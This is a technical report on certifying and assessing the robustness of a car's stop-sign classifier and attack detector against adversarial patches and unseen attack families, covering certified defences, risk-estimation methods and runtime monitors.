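*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much larger gains on CIFAR-10 when the size of a change is measured as the sum of all pixel changes. At a radius of 3, it reports a certified accuracy of 81.0%, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method it lists. The method replaces sampling with calculations on a simplified, locally linear version of the network, so a reviewer should ask for a proof that the guarantee holds for the real network. The claim also deserves close examination because it is a sudden jump over earlier results, as with the detectors that Tramèr checked.

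### Certificates for patches

Stickers need a different set of allowed changes. The attacker may change the pixels inside one small square by any amount and place the square anywhere in the image, but can't change anything outside it.

PatchCleanser, a defence from 2022, gives guarantees over this set by covering parts of the image with masks. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied it to German road signs. The larger test used images of 128 by 128 pixels and a patch of 20 by 20, or 2.4% of the image. It used 36 overlapping masks of 38 by 38 pixels, placed so that at least one completely covers the patch wherever it is.

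Certifying a clean image of a stop sign requires running the classifier with each mask alone and with every pair of masks, 666 combinations in all. If the output is "stop" every time, no patch of the size the masks are designed to cover can change the system's final answer.

The reasoning starts from the mask that covers the patch. With that mask in place, the attacked image is identical to the clean one, so the answer is "stop", and it stays "stop" when the system adds any second mask. The system doesn't know which mask this is, but it can work out the right label from the 36 single-mask answers:

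- If they all agree, they must all be "stop".
- If they disagree and the most common answer is "stop", the system retests each dissenting mask with every second mask. One of these second masks covers the patch and changes the answer back to "stop". The dissenting answer is therefore inconsistent, and the system rejects it.
- If the most common answer is wrong, the mask that covers the patch is one of the dissenters. Its answer is "stop" with every second mask, so the system accepts it and overrules the majority.

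This worked badly on signs at first. A normally trained ResNet-50 classifier had a certified accuracy of only 4.8%, because a mask over the centre hides the digits or symbol that identify the sign. With a smaller network, the four central masks caused errors on 50% to 59% of images. None of the 651 speed-limit signs got a certificate.

Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifiers on images covered by pairs of the same masks. This raised ResNet-50's certified accuracy to 60.0%, while the defended system's accuracy on clean images fell only from 96.1% to 93.7%. When they added real attack patches, the system's accuracy was 85.7%. These patches targeted the classifier without its defence, so an attacker who adapted to the defence might lower accuracy further, but not below 60.0% on the same test images.

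### Current results

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses only one round of masks and reports a certified accuracy on ImageNet of 75.5% against a patch covering 2% of the image, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. Its masks cover every possible patch six times. If the classifier's answers for the masked images disagree and one label appears exactly six times, the system returns that label. Otherwise it returns the most common one.

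Their theorems establish how many masks it takes to cover the patch, but not that this vote gives the right label. Suppose the six masks over the patch give the correct label, "stop", and the attacker's patch makes the classifier label a seventh masked image "stop" and all the others "yield". No label appears exactly six times, so the system returns "yield". Unless the certification procedure rules out this case, the 75.5% isn't a guarantee.

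*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested PatchCURE, a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser, on ImageNet. The table includes the results.

| Study | Images | Allowed change | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | Total change up to 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | Total change up to 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
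| Zhou and colleagues (PatchCURE) | ImageNet | One patch, 0.5% of the image | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues (PatchCURE) | ImageNet | One patch, 2% of the image | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| Lyu and colleagues (claimed) | ImageNet | One patch, 2% of the image | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| Saxena and colleagues | Road signs | One patch, 2.4% of the image | 93.7% | 60.0% |

If a system's certified accuracy is 60%, some of the other 40% of images may also be safe from attack, but the system can't prove it. Certified accuracy is also an average over test images. Saxena and colleagues used 2,000 images, which leaves a sampling error of about two percentage points, and signs from another country could give a different result.

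### What a patch certificate assumes

The guarantee covers only patches that fit under a mask, so shape matters as well as area. A two-pixel-wide strip of tape across the whole sign image would cover only 1.6% of it, less than the 2.4% in the test by Saxena and colleagues. But the guarantee wouldn't apply, because no mask in their set covers the whole strip.

The guarantee also doesn't apply to two stickers. To guarantee the right answer against two patches, the classifier must be right under every combination of four masks. Zhou and colleagues found that this held for only 15.6% of ImageNet images when each patch covered 2% of the image. For two patches of 48 by 48 pixels or more, PatchCURE couldn't certify any images.

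The proof also assumes that pixels outside the patch stay exactly the same. All the patches in the sign experiments were digital. A real sticker might cast a shadow, and Hawkins's road-sign pipeline includes software that evens out the light levels in the image before classification. A bright sticker could change that correction and so alter pixels all over the frame. It could also shift the box that the object detector draws around the sign. The manufacturer would have to extend the proof to these steps or show by testing that the sticker doesn't affect them.

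### Certificates on the road

In testing, engineers start with a clean image and know the correct label, but a car on the road has neither. Zhou and colleagues show that existing masking methods can never certify an image if a patch has already changed its predicted label from, say, "stop" to "yield". The certificate requires all the predictions to agree, but the classifier predicts "yield" for the unmasked image and "stop" when a mask covers the patch. PatchCleanser may still recover the correct label, but can't certify it.

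MRCert uses up to four masks to deal with this. The MRCert paper reports tests on 500 ImageNet images attacked with patches covering 0.5% of each image. Of the images that the patches caused to be misclassified, MRCert returned and certified the correct label for 35.1%, compared with none for PatchCURE. With patches covering 2%, it did so for 24.8%. The guarantee assumes that every image is either clean or has one patch of limited size, and that the classifier would have labelled the clean image correctly.

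It is less demanding to guarantee an alarm than to guarantee the right label. A simple certified detector raises an alarm if any single mask changes the classifier's answer. If a patch turns "stop" into "yield", the mask that covers the patch changes the answer back to "stop", which triggers the alarm. This guarantee applies to every sign that the classifier reads correctly under each single mask. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) tested a more elaborate detector on road signs and two other sets of images, and reports that it could certify almost all the images that the classifier labelled correctly.

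This kind of guarantee fits the manufacturer's attack detector well, but it doesn't limit false alarms. The simple detector would raise an alarm on at least half of clean signs with the small, normally trained sign classifier that Saxena and colleagues tested, because the central masks often change the classifier's answer.

### PROSAC

The certificate in *PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is closer to a library test. An attack usually has settings the attacker can choose, such as the number and size of its steps, so a tester who tries only one combination may miss a more harmful one. *PROSAC* tests whether the attack stays below a chosen success rate at every combination in a fixed list.

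For each combination, the attack's risk is the share of images that the model labels correctly before the attack and wrongly afterwards. The procedure starts from the assumption that at least one combination has a risk above *α*. For each combination, it calculates a p-value, which is small if the observed results would be unlikely at a risk above *α*. It certifies the model only if every p-value is at most *ζ*. The probability of certifying an unsafe model is therefore at most *ζ*.

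Feng and colleagues set *α* to 10% and *ζ* to 5%, and tested nine image classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet images. By their formula, a model passes if no combination produces more than about 80 such errors. Trying every combination is slow, so they used a search method that concentrates on the most harmful ones and applied a stricter threshold to allow for search errors. In a check with 100 combinations, once the search had run long enough, it gave a more cautious result than trying them all.

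**PROSAC's guarantee covers one named attack, at the listed settings, with a fixed limit on the change to the image.** Feng and colleagues ran it separately for four attacks: projected gradient descent, a version of it with momentum, and two black-box attacks, GenAttack and BanditAttack. A certificate for one of these attacks doesn't cover the other three or an unseen family of attacks.

The guarantees in this section differ in what they leave the attacker free to choose.

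| Guarantee | Method of attack | Size of change | What it applies to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smoothing or a built-in limit | Any | Total change below the radius | One image |
| Patch certificate | Any | Unlimited inside one small patch | One image |
| PROSAC | One named attack, at every listed setting | Fixed in advance | The average over similar images |

PROSAC could still improve the manufacturer's library. For the acoustic attacks, for example, the same statistical method could cover a whole list of frequencies.

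### Training for unforeseen attacks

Several earlier projects trained classifiers to resist unfamiliar attacks but didn't provide a proof for each image. ImageNet-UA, a benchmark first published in 2019, tests classifiers on attacks that developers aren't supposed to use in training, such as simulated fog and snow. Resistance to unforeseen attacks is the right thing to measure, but the benchmark still relies on a list of attacks, and these are no longer unforeseen once developers start designing for them.

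Perceptual adversarial training, from 2020, replaces the list of attacks with a broader set of changes. It trains the classifier on harmful changes that are small according to a neural network's estimate of how different two images look. This set can include slight shifts in colour or shape that a limit on changes to pixel values would exclude. However, a sticker on a stop sign may well fall outside the set because it is easy to see.

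This kind of training doesn't produce a certificate, even for the set of changes it targets. Brau and colleagues explain that developers train on the most harmful changes they can find, but there may be worse ones.

In 2022 Dai and colleagues proved a bound on how much worse a model can do against an unforeseen attack than against the attacks in its training. The bound depends on how much further the new attack can move the features inside the model. An engineer can measure this for a known attack but has to assume it for an unseen family.

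MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark, tested 16 defended models against 180 attacks (nine types at 20 strengths each). Training had made the models more robust on average, but in the worst case they all did worse than random guessing.

More recent work doesn't seem to have solved this problem. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier, for example, could still miss almost every attack of a kind it wasn't trained on. The clearest progress since 2025 has come from choosing a set of changes first and then training the classifier so that its robustness to them can be proved, as Hu and colleagues did for small changes and Saxena and colleagues did for patches. None of these studies shows that the gains extend to attacks outside the chosen set.

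### Whether certification amounts to security

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". They point out that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different label, but doesn't show that the current label is right or that nobody has already attacked the input. A classifier that always answers "speed limit" with a probability of 75% would get a certificate for every image, including every stop sign.

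They make three further objections. Attackers who can see the certificates can use them to guide their search for a harmful input. Attackers can also choose a kind of change that the certificate doesn't measure, such as a rotation. And the word "guarantee" may persuade managers that they don't need other protection. In their view, the absence of a certificate may be the only reliable information that certification currently gives a deployed system.

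The objection about wrong labels is strong against a certificate that a car calculates on the road, but much weaker against certified accuracy on a test bench, which counts only images the classifier labels correctly. The objection about other kinds of change applies to both. Zaro's tree-based detectors provably resisted almost all altered attacks within set limits but still missed many attacks from held-out families.

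*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends certificates for small pixel changes as a minimum requirement for security-critical systems, because a system that fails under tiny changes is unlikely to be safe against larger ones. The paper also argues that certification ends the cycle in which researchers publish a defence and others break it, at least within the chosen set of changes.

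For an assurance case, the better argument for certificates seems to be that a reviewer can check their limits. People could argue over whether a claim to have tested "stickers" includes tape, but an engineer can measure the tape to find out whether a patch certificate covers it. The table applies the same check to typical attacks from the manufacturer's five families.

| Family | Within a total change of 1.16? | Within one 20 by 20 pixel patch? |
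| --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel changes | Only very small ones | Only if they stay inside the patch |
| Stickers | No | One small sticker, if nothing else in the image changes |
| Projected light | No | Only a small spot |
| Acoustic disturbance | No, since blur affects the whole image | No |
| Electromagnetic injection | No, for visible strips | No, for strips across the image |

Neither certificate gives much assurance against the last two families of attacks. Even for single patches, the best certified accuracy on road signs here is 60%, while the sign model has to detect stop signs in 95% of frames. The two figures measure different things, and a manufacturer couldn't use the first to show that the model meets the second under attack. It could claim that, for 60% of the test images, no single patch of the stated size can change the label, and use the library results to support a separate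 claim about the other attacks.

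## Estimating the risk from uncatalogued attacks

A manufacturer with good library results and a patch certificate still has to estimate the risk from attacks that neither covers. It can divide attacks into known and unseen families and combine the two miss rates into one figure. This calculation requires the share of future attacks that will come from unseen families, and the statistical methods for estimating that share assume that future attacks will resemble past ones.

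### The miss-rate equation

Let *u* be the share of attacks that come from unseen families, *k* the detector's miss rate on known families, and *n* its miss rate on unseen ones. The overall miss rate is then

*m* = (1 − *u*)*k* + *un*

If the sign-off tolerates a miss rate of at most *L*, and *n* is larger than *k*, rearranging gives

*u* ≤ (*L* − *k*) / (*n* − *k*)

Suppose the manufacturer in the stop-sign example has fixed its detector's weakness on acoustic attacks, so that *k* is 1%. Suppose also that *n* is 60% and the limit is 5%. (All three figures are invented.) Then *u* can be at most 4/59, or about 6.8%, so the detector would exceed the limit if seven in 100 attacks came from outside the library.

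| Miss rate on known families | Miss rate on unseen families | Largest tolerable share of unseen attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 60% | 6.8% |
| 0% | 60% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 30% | 13.8% |
| 1% | 100% | 4.0% |

Perfect detection of known attacks would raise the tolerable share of unseen attacks by only 1.5 percentage points, while halving the miss rate on unseen families would roughly double it. For *k*, the miss rate on known attacks, the manufacturer should use the upper confidence bound instead of the observed rate. It has no such bound for *n*, the miss rate on unseen families, because miss rates in held-out-family tests ranged from zero to 100%. The cautious choice is to assume that the detector misses every unseen attack, which makes the tolerable share 4.0%.

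The calculation so far treats *u* as fixed, but an attacker may be able to choose it. When *n* is larger than *k*, the overall miss rate rises with *u*, so an attacker who wants to get past the detector and can use an unseen family will always use one. **For that attacker, *u* is 1 and the overall miss rate is *n*, here 60%**, regardless of *k*.

A value of *u* between 0 and 1 makes sense only for a whole population of attackers, most of whom copy published methods. Even then, *u* can rise quickly if one inventive attacker sells a working kit for a new attack, because others can use the kit without inventing anything themselves.

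### The Good–Turing estimate

The best-known way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is to divide the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces this method to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who were working on the German navy's Enigma cipher during the Second World War.

Suppose an industry body has collected 200 confirmed attacks on vehicle cameras, and six families appear only once. The estimated chance that the next attack comes from a new family is 6/200, or 3%. If the library contains every family in the collection, *u* is 3% and the overall miss rate is about 2.8%, well within the limit.

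This works because we can treat each attack as if it had arrived last. Six of the 200 would then have been new, because their families don't appear among the other 199. If the next attack comes from the same source as the others, its chance of being new should be about 6 in 200, or slightly lower, because it has 200 predecessors instead of 199.

The estimate is therefore slightly too high on average. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) confirms this with simulated software bugs. In one simulation with 20 bugs and 100 encounters, users had met every bug in about 89% of samples, so almost nothing was left to find, but the estimate still averaged 0.6%.

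However, an average is of limited use to a manufacturer with only one sample, and six is a small count. If the number of families seen once varies like an ordinary random count, its long-run average could be as high as 11.8, at 95% confidence. That would make *u* about 5.9%, much closer to the limit of 6.8%.

*Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) proposes corrections for estimates from samples this fragile, including estimates of how many kinds remain unseen. The more fragile the sample, the closer the corrected estimate moves to the middle of the possible range. That may be the best guess when little is known, but a safety case needs an upper limit. The number of unseen families is also a different quantity from *u*. Fifty unseen families might together account for 1% of attacks, or a single one might account for 20%.

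The estimate also depends on how people group the attacks into families. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies Good–Turing to deployed machine-learning systems, using operating states instead of families, and describes defining those states as a key step. In the example of 200 attacks, an analyst could merge the six families that appear only once into two broader families of three attacks each, which would lower the estimate to 0%. Another analyst could keep those six separate and split off ten sticker attacks as ten more families, which would raise the estimate to 16/200, or 8%.

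Either grouping can be used honestly, but each needs its own value of *n*. A detector trained on many stickers will probably miss new sticker designs less often than new physical methods. Combining the 8% with a miss rate of 60% would therefore exaggerate the risk, and combining the 0% with any miss rate would hide it.

### Good–Turing in software testing

Good–Turing has worked best in fuzzing, where a program generates huge numbers of inputs for another program and checks for crashes. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats each path through the tested program as a species and each generated input as an observation. If no input has caused a crash, a crash can only come from a path that no input has taken. The chance that the next input exposes a vulnerability is then at most the chance that it takes a new path.

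Twelve hours into one test, the estimated chance of finding a new path was seven in a million per input, and a new path appeared about every 90 seconds. After 24 hours, finding a new path would take about 15 minutes. A tester can decide in advance what chance is acceptable and stop when the estimate falls below it. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) adds one more bound to the chain, since the chance that an input covers new code is no greater than the expected number of new pieces of code per input.

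This works because the tester controls the source of the inputs. The simplest fuzzers draw each input independently from one unchanging distribution, as the estimate requires. Greybox fuzzers violate this requirement because they keep the inputs that reach new code and build the next ones from them, so the chance of finding a particular error rises during the test. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) called this adaptive bias and developed two new classes of estimator to deal with it.

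People who attack cars also learn from what worked, so the same bias should affect any estimate based on their past attacks. But the manufacturer can't inspect how they search, as a tester can with a fuzzer, and doesn't know how many of their attempts failed.

### Why a library is the wrong sample

Good–Turing does not give a valid estimate when applied to the manufacturer's own library, because the method requires families to appear as often as attackers use them, and the test team chose how many attacks to include from each family. The library has five families with 300 attacks each, so no family appears exactly once and the estimate is 0/1,500. The estimate would be zero for any library in which every included family has at least two attacks, however many families are missing.

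Published research is also a poor sample of real attacks. Researchers get credit for new methods, so a collection of papers will contain many attack families that appear only once. Criminals have more reason to reuse whatever is cheap and reliable. Estimates of the risk from uncatalogued attacks that are based on papers could therefore be too high. They could also be too low, because attackers keep their best methods to themselves.

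Real incidents would be the right kind of data, but the manufacturer learns about them partly through the detector. Suppose the industry's 200 attacks are all ones that detectors flagged, with the miss rates above. The detectors flag 99% of known attacks but only 40% of unseen ones, so unseen attacks are underrepresented in the collection. If they make up a share *v* of flagged attacks, their share of all attacks is

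*u* = *v*(1 − *k*) / (*v*(1 − *k*) + (1 − *v*)(1 − *n*))

With *v* at 3%, *u* is 7.1% and the overall miss rate is 5.2%, so a detector that had seemed to pass comfortably fails.

Liu and colleagues' guarantee for unknown categories, which needs an upper limit on the unknown share, would run into the same difficulty.

Engineers face a related problem with unknown driving situations, such as a mattress in the road or an unfamiliar kind of vehicle. They could count the types of situation that appear only once in their recordings and use the same estimate. The recordings would have to represent the roads, seasons and traffic that the vehicle will meet later. This is difficult, but engineers can get closer by driving in more places. Unlike these chance hazards, an attacker might well look for situations that the recordings don't cover.

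### Reliability by operational profile

The miss-rate equation has only two groups of attacks, but the same idea works with any number of groups and with ordinary errors. Reliability engineers use an operational profile, which gives the probability that each possible input will be the next one. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, apply this to classifiers in four steps:

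1. Divide the possible inputs into small cells.
2. Estimate the probability that the next input falls in each cell.
3. Estimate how often the classifier is wrong within each cell.
4. Multiply the two figures for each cell and add up the results.

A demonstration with only two features used 62,500 cells. Images would need far too many, so the method compresses the image data first and then tests a random sample of small regions.

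Dong and colleagues assume, among other things, that the data represent future use, but they say this may not hold because developers often collect similar amounts of data for every class. For ordinary driving, engineers can reweight the data or update the profile as vehicles send back recordings.

Dong and colleagues also assume that all inputs within each small cell are equally likely, which causes more trouble when there is an attacker. Suppose the classifier misreads one input in 1,000 in a certain cell. The method gives that cell an error rate of 0.1%, which is right for random variations in light or camera noise. But an attacker who searches the cell for the bad input will find it and use it every time, so the error rate under attack is 100%. The method accounts only for robustness to random changes.

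### Conservative Bayesian inference

When tests produce few or no failures, an assessor may want to use other evidence, such as the presence of a simple, well-checked backup system. Bayesian statistics allows this. The assessor states how likely each failure rate seems before testing (the prior), then updates those probabilities with the test results. But few people can honestly assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and when failures are rare, the made-up details of the prior can determine the estimate.

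Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask the assessor for much less. The assessor states a confidence *θ* that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal *ε*, plus a lower limit that no real system can beat. Many priors fit those statements, and the method uses whichever gives the least confidence in the claim. If *N* tests produce no failures, the confidence that the failure rate is at most *p* (a looser bound than *ε*) is at least

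*θ*(1 − *ε*)ᴺ / (*θ*(1 − *ε*)ᴺ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ᴺ)

Good and bad systems are hardest to tell apart in this worst case, where the good one barely meets the goal and the bad one barely violates the claim.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are as safe as human drivers. Standard statistics gives 275 million miles. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than humans needs 69 million, but one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. No amount of driving can support a claim that the cars are more than 100 times safer, because the assessor hasn't said how likely that is.

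The same formula works for attack tests. Showing a miss rate of at most 1% on one family takes about 300 tests without a miss. If the manufacturer is already 90% confident that the rate is at most 0.1%, 83 tests are enough. That confidence has to come from evidence other than the library results, or those results would be counted twice.

None of this covers unseen attack families, because the formula assumes the failure rate stays constant. Zhao and colleagues also studied a car that moves to a new city, which is closer to an attacker changing methods. If the car has driven the 69 million miles in the first city and the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, the car needs no more testing. If the assessor is only 99% confident, it needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million.

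Under the same theorem, if the assessor's confidence that the new conditions are no worse falls to 10% or less, the guaranteed confidence in the car is zero, however far it has driven in either city. This 10% threshold is the assessor's initial doubt about the engineering goal. An attacker changes methods to make conditions worse for the detector, so an assessor would struggle to justify even 10% confidence that they are no worse.

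*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) applies the approach to a monitor that allows or blocks a vehicle's planned action, a classifier much like an attack detector. The paper requires a stable pattern of use within a fixed set of conditions, such as dry city streets by day with one software version.

Salako and Muhammad found that a vague record of failures can make the monitor look better than it is. Suppose the assessor assumes only that the monitor's total failure rate can't be below some tiny value. This assumption allows for a good monitor that raises false alarms but never misses a danger. A single miss would then prove that the monitor isn't good, and the guaranteed confidence would drop to zero permanently. An assessor who records only that one failure occurred doesn't see this problem and can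 regain confidence after enough further success. The researchers show that the problem goes away if the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each type of failure. This is a practical reason to log the attack detector's misses and false alarms separately.

### Whether security can be measured like reliability

In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993), Bev Littlewood and colleagues asked whether security could be measured as reliability engineers measure how often a system fails in use, for example by the rate of successful breaches. They considered measuring breaches against attackers' effort instead of time. A month of resisting a skilled team is some evidence that a car is secure, but a year in which nobody attacks it is not. They called the work tentative and listed questions that would have to be settled first.

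Measuring effort does avoid one difficulty, since "a team of four failed to defeat the detector in 60 days" is a factual claim that doesn't require a value for *u*. But it measures the first attacker's effort. Once that attacker publishes the method, the next one may need only an afternoon, so a single measure can't cover both. The result also depends heavily on the team's skill, as Carlini and Wagner found when their second attempt on a detector succeeded far more often than their first.

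### The case that attacks are too rare to matter

The calculations so far assume that somebody attacks. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that attacks on most companies are too rare to justify a robust model. They note that robust training can take 100 to over 1,000 times the computing of ordinary training, and that robust models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

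Their risk model compares the expected cost of errors. Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary model, *z* the accuracy lost by making it robust, and *p* the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs *c* and a successful attack costs *a*. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model gets attacked inputs wrong only as often as others. The two models are equally costly when

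*c*(1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *ap* = (*c*(1 − *p*) + *ap*)(1 − *A* + *z*)

Solving for *z* gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

*z* = *apA* / (*c*(1 − *p*) + *ap*)

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the largest acceptable loss of accuracy is *pA*. For a model with 95% accuracy and attacks on 1% of inputs, this is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. The cost of extra training makes the robust model even less attractive.

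Raff and colleagues also point to cheaper protection, such as limiting who can query the model or retraining it every few months so that old attacks stop working. They add that attackers often have easier options. For example, someone who wants a car to run a stop sign could steal the sign. This is a good argument, but it doesn't cover every attacker. A missing sign endangers all drivers and is easy to notice, whereas an infrared lamp might affect only automated cars and leave no trace.

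They make exceptions for governments, banks, and companies whose models go into other companies' products. They conclude from their case studies that robust methods help most after a data breach, or when a company ships its model to users who can take it apart. One case involved an antivirus product that attackers could study at home and then evade.

### Testing the argument on the stop sign

A sign classifier falls under at least one of these exceptions, because anyone who buys the car has a copy of the model. The manufacturer may also have bought the classifier from a supplier. The classifier is therefore a strong candidate for a robust model under Raff and colleagues' criteria.

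The risk model gives a less clear answer. Mask training reduced the accuracy of Saxena and colleagues' sign classifier from 96.1% to 93.7%. If one camera frame in a million is attacked, then under the model's assumptions the defence is worth that loss only if a successful attack on a frame does at least about 25,600 times as much harm as an ordinary error. An ordinary misread frame does almost no harm, while an attack can make the classifier misread a sign in every frame and cause a crash, so the true ratio could easily be above or below 25,600.

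Dong and colleagues trained a small robot to recognise five traffic signs, including stop signs. Training on attacked images reduced its average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warn that a loss this large could make the robot less reliable overall.

Even a low attack rate can produce many attacks when the fleet is large. Suppose a million cars each pass 20 stop signs a day, and someone attacks one approach in a million. That makes 20 attacks a day. If they all come from unseen attack families, a detector that misses 60% of such attacks lets 12 through. The low attack rate alone is not enough to judge whether this is tolerable, because that depends on how many of the 12 would cause a crash.

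Relying on rarity also requires evidence that attacks are rare. Raff and colleagues recommend having people check a random sample of inputs, which puts an upper limit on *p*. If 3,000 checked approaches contain no attack, the limit is about 0.1%. Lowering it to one in a million takes three million checks, and people might not recognise an infrared or electromagnetic attack in a recording. The limit also applies only to the period sampled, and the rate could rise the week after a successful attack makes the news.

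### Whether the unseen share stays stable

A fixed library goes out of date, so *u* should tend to rise until the manufacturer updates the library. Researchers published an attack in 2024 that intercepts camera data, one in 2025 that produces coloured strips, and one in 2026 that uses changing near-infrared patterns. By this small, informal count, a library completed in 2023 would have missed about one new method or variant a year. This is a rate of publication, and real attackers may adopt these methods much later or never. Raff and colleagues note a lack of attacks observed in the wild, which leaves little data for estimating how *u* has changed.

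The calculation is very sensitive to small changes. If *u* starts at 3% and rises by two percentage points a year, it passes the 6.8% limit in just under two years. If it rises twice as fast, it passes the limit in just under one year.

Programs that build attacks automatically could make new attack families appear faster. In the Go experiments by Tseng and colleagues, training a new attack took far less computing than training the defence it beat. That result comes from a game with perfect simulation and can't be converted into a rate of new families on the road, but it suggests that past attacks by people are a poor guide to *u* once attackers can automate the search. Raff and colleagues expect attacks on the model to eventually become the easiest ones left as companies improve the rest of their security. They therefore advise companies to include robustness in their long-term plans.

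The manufacturer can lower *u* again by adding new families and retraining the detector, but this weakens its other evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests can support a reliability claim only if they use the same version of the software. Zhao and colleagues use the same theorem as for the second city to allow some credit for an earlier version, if the assessor has good reason to think the new one is no worse. A manufacturer that updates its detector often will have a more current library but a shorter record for each version.

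## What a sign-off should require

Nobody can measure in advance what share of attacks will come from unseen families, so whoever approves the car shouldn't rely on the detector to catch attacks of that kind. The sign-off (the decision that customers may use the car under stated conditions) is easier to defend if a missed attack does little harm, which depends mostly on the rest of the vehicle.

### Making the classifier's mistakes matter less

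Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, lists three ways to justify using an AI component that will sometimes fail:

- the rest of the system stays safe whatever the component does
- other components, or people, stop its failures from causing harm
- the component prevents greater risks than it creates.

At most stop signs, the manufacturer can argue that the car stays safe whatever the classifier does. Suppose the car carries a map of stop signs and follows three rules:

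1. If the map shows a stop sign, the car stops, even if the camera sees a different sign or none.
2. If the camera sees a stop sign that isn't on the map, the car also stops, but it brakes gently.
3. If the attack detector raises an alarm, the car slows down and treats the next junction as a stop.

An attacker who fools only the camera can't make this car run a mapped stop sign. The camera matters only where the map has no sign, for example at new roadworks. Suppose 2% of stop signs are missing from the map and the detector misses 60% of unseen attacks. (All the manufacturer's figures in this section are invented.) An unseen attack on a randomly chosen sign then succeeds at most 1.2% of the time. But an attacker can choose a temporary sign that isn't on the map, where the attack succeeds up to 60% of the time.

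Adelard points out that showing every output is safe doesn't justify using AI, because a random number generator would pass the same test. The classifier adds almost nothing at mapped signs and is useful at unmapped ones, which is also where an attack can still do harm.

The limit on braking protects against false stop signs, such as the projected one in *GhostImage*. Ignoring reaction time, stopping from 50 km/h within 80 metres requires a deceleration of 1.2 m/s². If the manufacturer caps braking on camera evidence alone at 2.5 m/s², the car can still stop for any sign it reads at least 39 metres away, and a projected sign causes a slow stop instead of an emergency one. However, the car will overrun a real, unmapped sign that it first reads at 20 metres, because stopping in that distance requires 4.8 m/s².

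### Monitors and the fallback

For failures that the system can't tolerate, Adelard describes an architecture built around three regions. The operational envelope is the range of conditions in which people will use the system, the safe region is where the system causes no hazard, and the effective region is where the supplier's tests show that it works. The envelope should lie inside both the safe and effective regions, and monitors should step in when the system leaves either of those two.

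An unseen attack is hard to place on this diagram because the classifier may fail completely while the car is on a mapped road in dry daylight, well inside the envelope. Adelard concedes that good performance isn't guaranteed everywhere in the effective region, since testing can miss isolated failures, and these are the failures an attacker searches for.

The table applies Adelard's three kinds of monitor to the stop sign.

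| Monitor | What it checks | Stop-sign example | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Environment | Whether conditions and inputs are in the expected range | Visibility and light level | A sticker in good weather |
| Health | The component's internal state | The classifier's confidence | An attack that leaves the classifier confident |
| Behaviour | Whether outputs stay within safe limits | A sign too large for its distance | A real sign that the classifier never reports |

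Environment monitors work best on conditions a car can measure directly. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) divides rain, fog and light into measured ranges for an automated parking system. Its worst class of fog means visibility below 60 metres, and a car that has to read signs at 80 metres should not rely on its camera in such fog. Checking whether an image resembles the training data is much harder, and Adelard advises against relying heavily on monitors that do this. Adelard also warns that a health monitor usually shares the weaknesses of the model it checks, and advises against treating a model's confidence as a probability in a reliability calculation.

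Plausibility checks on outputs can reject a stop sign that hovers over the road or appears in only one frame, but when an attack hides a sign, there is no output to check. Detecting the missing sign requires another source, such as the map, that shows where signs should be.

Monitors can also fail silently. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested language models that score prompts for harmful content. When answers were limited to 16 tokens (fragments of text), none of the three reasoning models produced a valid score in 100 attempts, because they ran out of tokens first. Software that reads an empty answer as a default score would hide this failure. In the car, a missing answer from a monitor should count as an alarm.

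Every monitor needs a recovery plan. Adelard expects an AI system to usually hand over to a person, since engineers would have used a conventional system if one could do the whole job. But a driver with under six seconds before the junction is a poor fallback. The map can do part of the job, so the car can slow down and follow it without waiting for the driver. If the car also loses its GPS position, it can approach every junction ready to give way, and then park. This response has to be safe even when nothing is wrong, because an attacker may trigger it on purpose.

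### When two channels fail together

If two channels each miss 10% of attacks, the share that both miss can be anywhere from zero to 10%, and it is 1% if their failures are independent. If the channels fail independently within each kind of attack, the chance that both miss is the sum of *w* × *p* × *q* over all kinds, where *w* is the kind's share of attacks and *p* and *q* are the shares of that kind that each channel misses.

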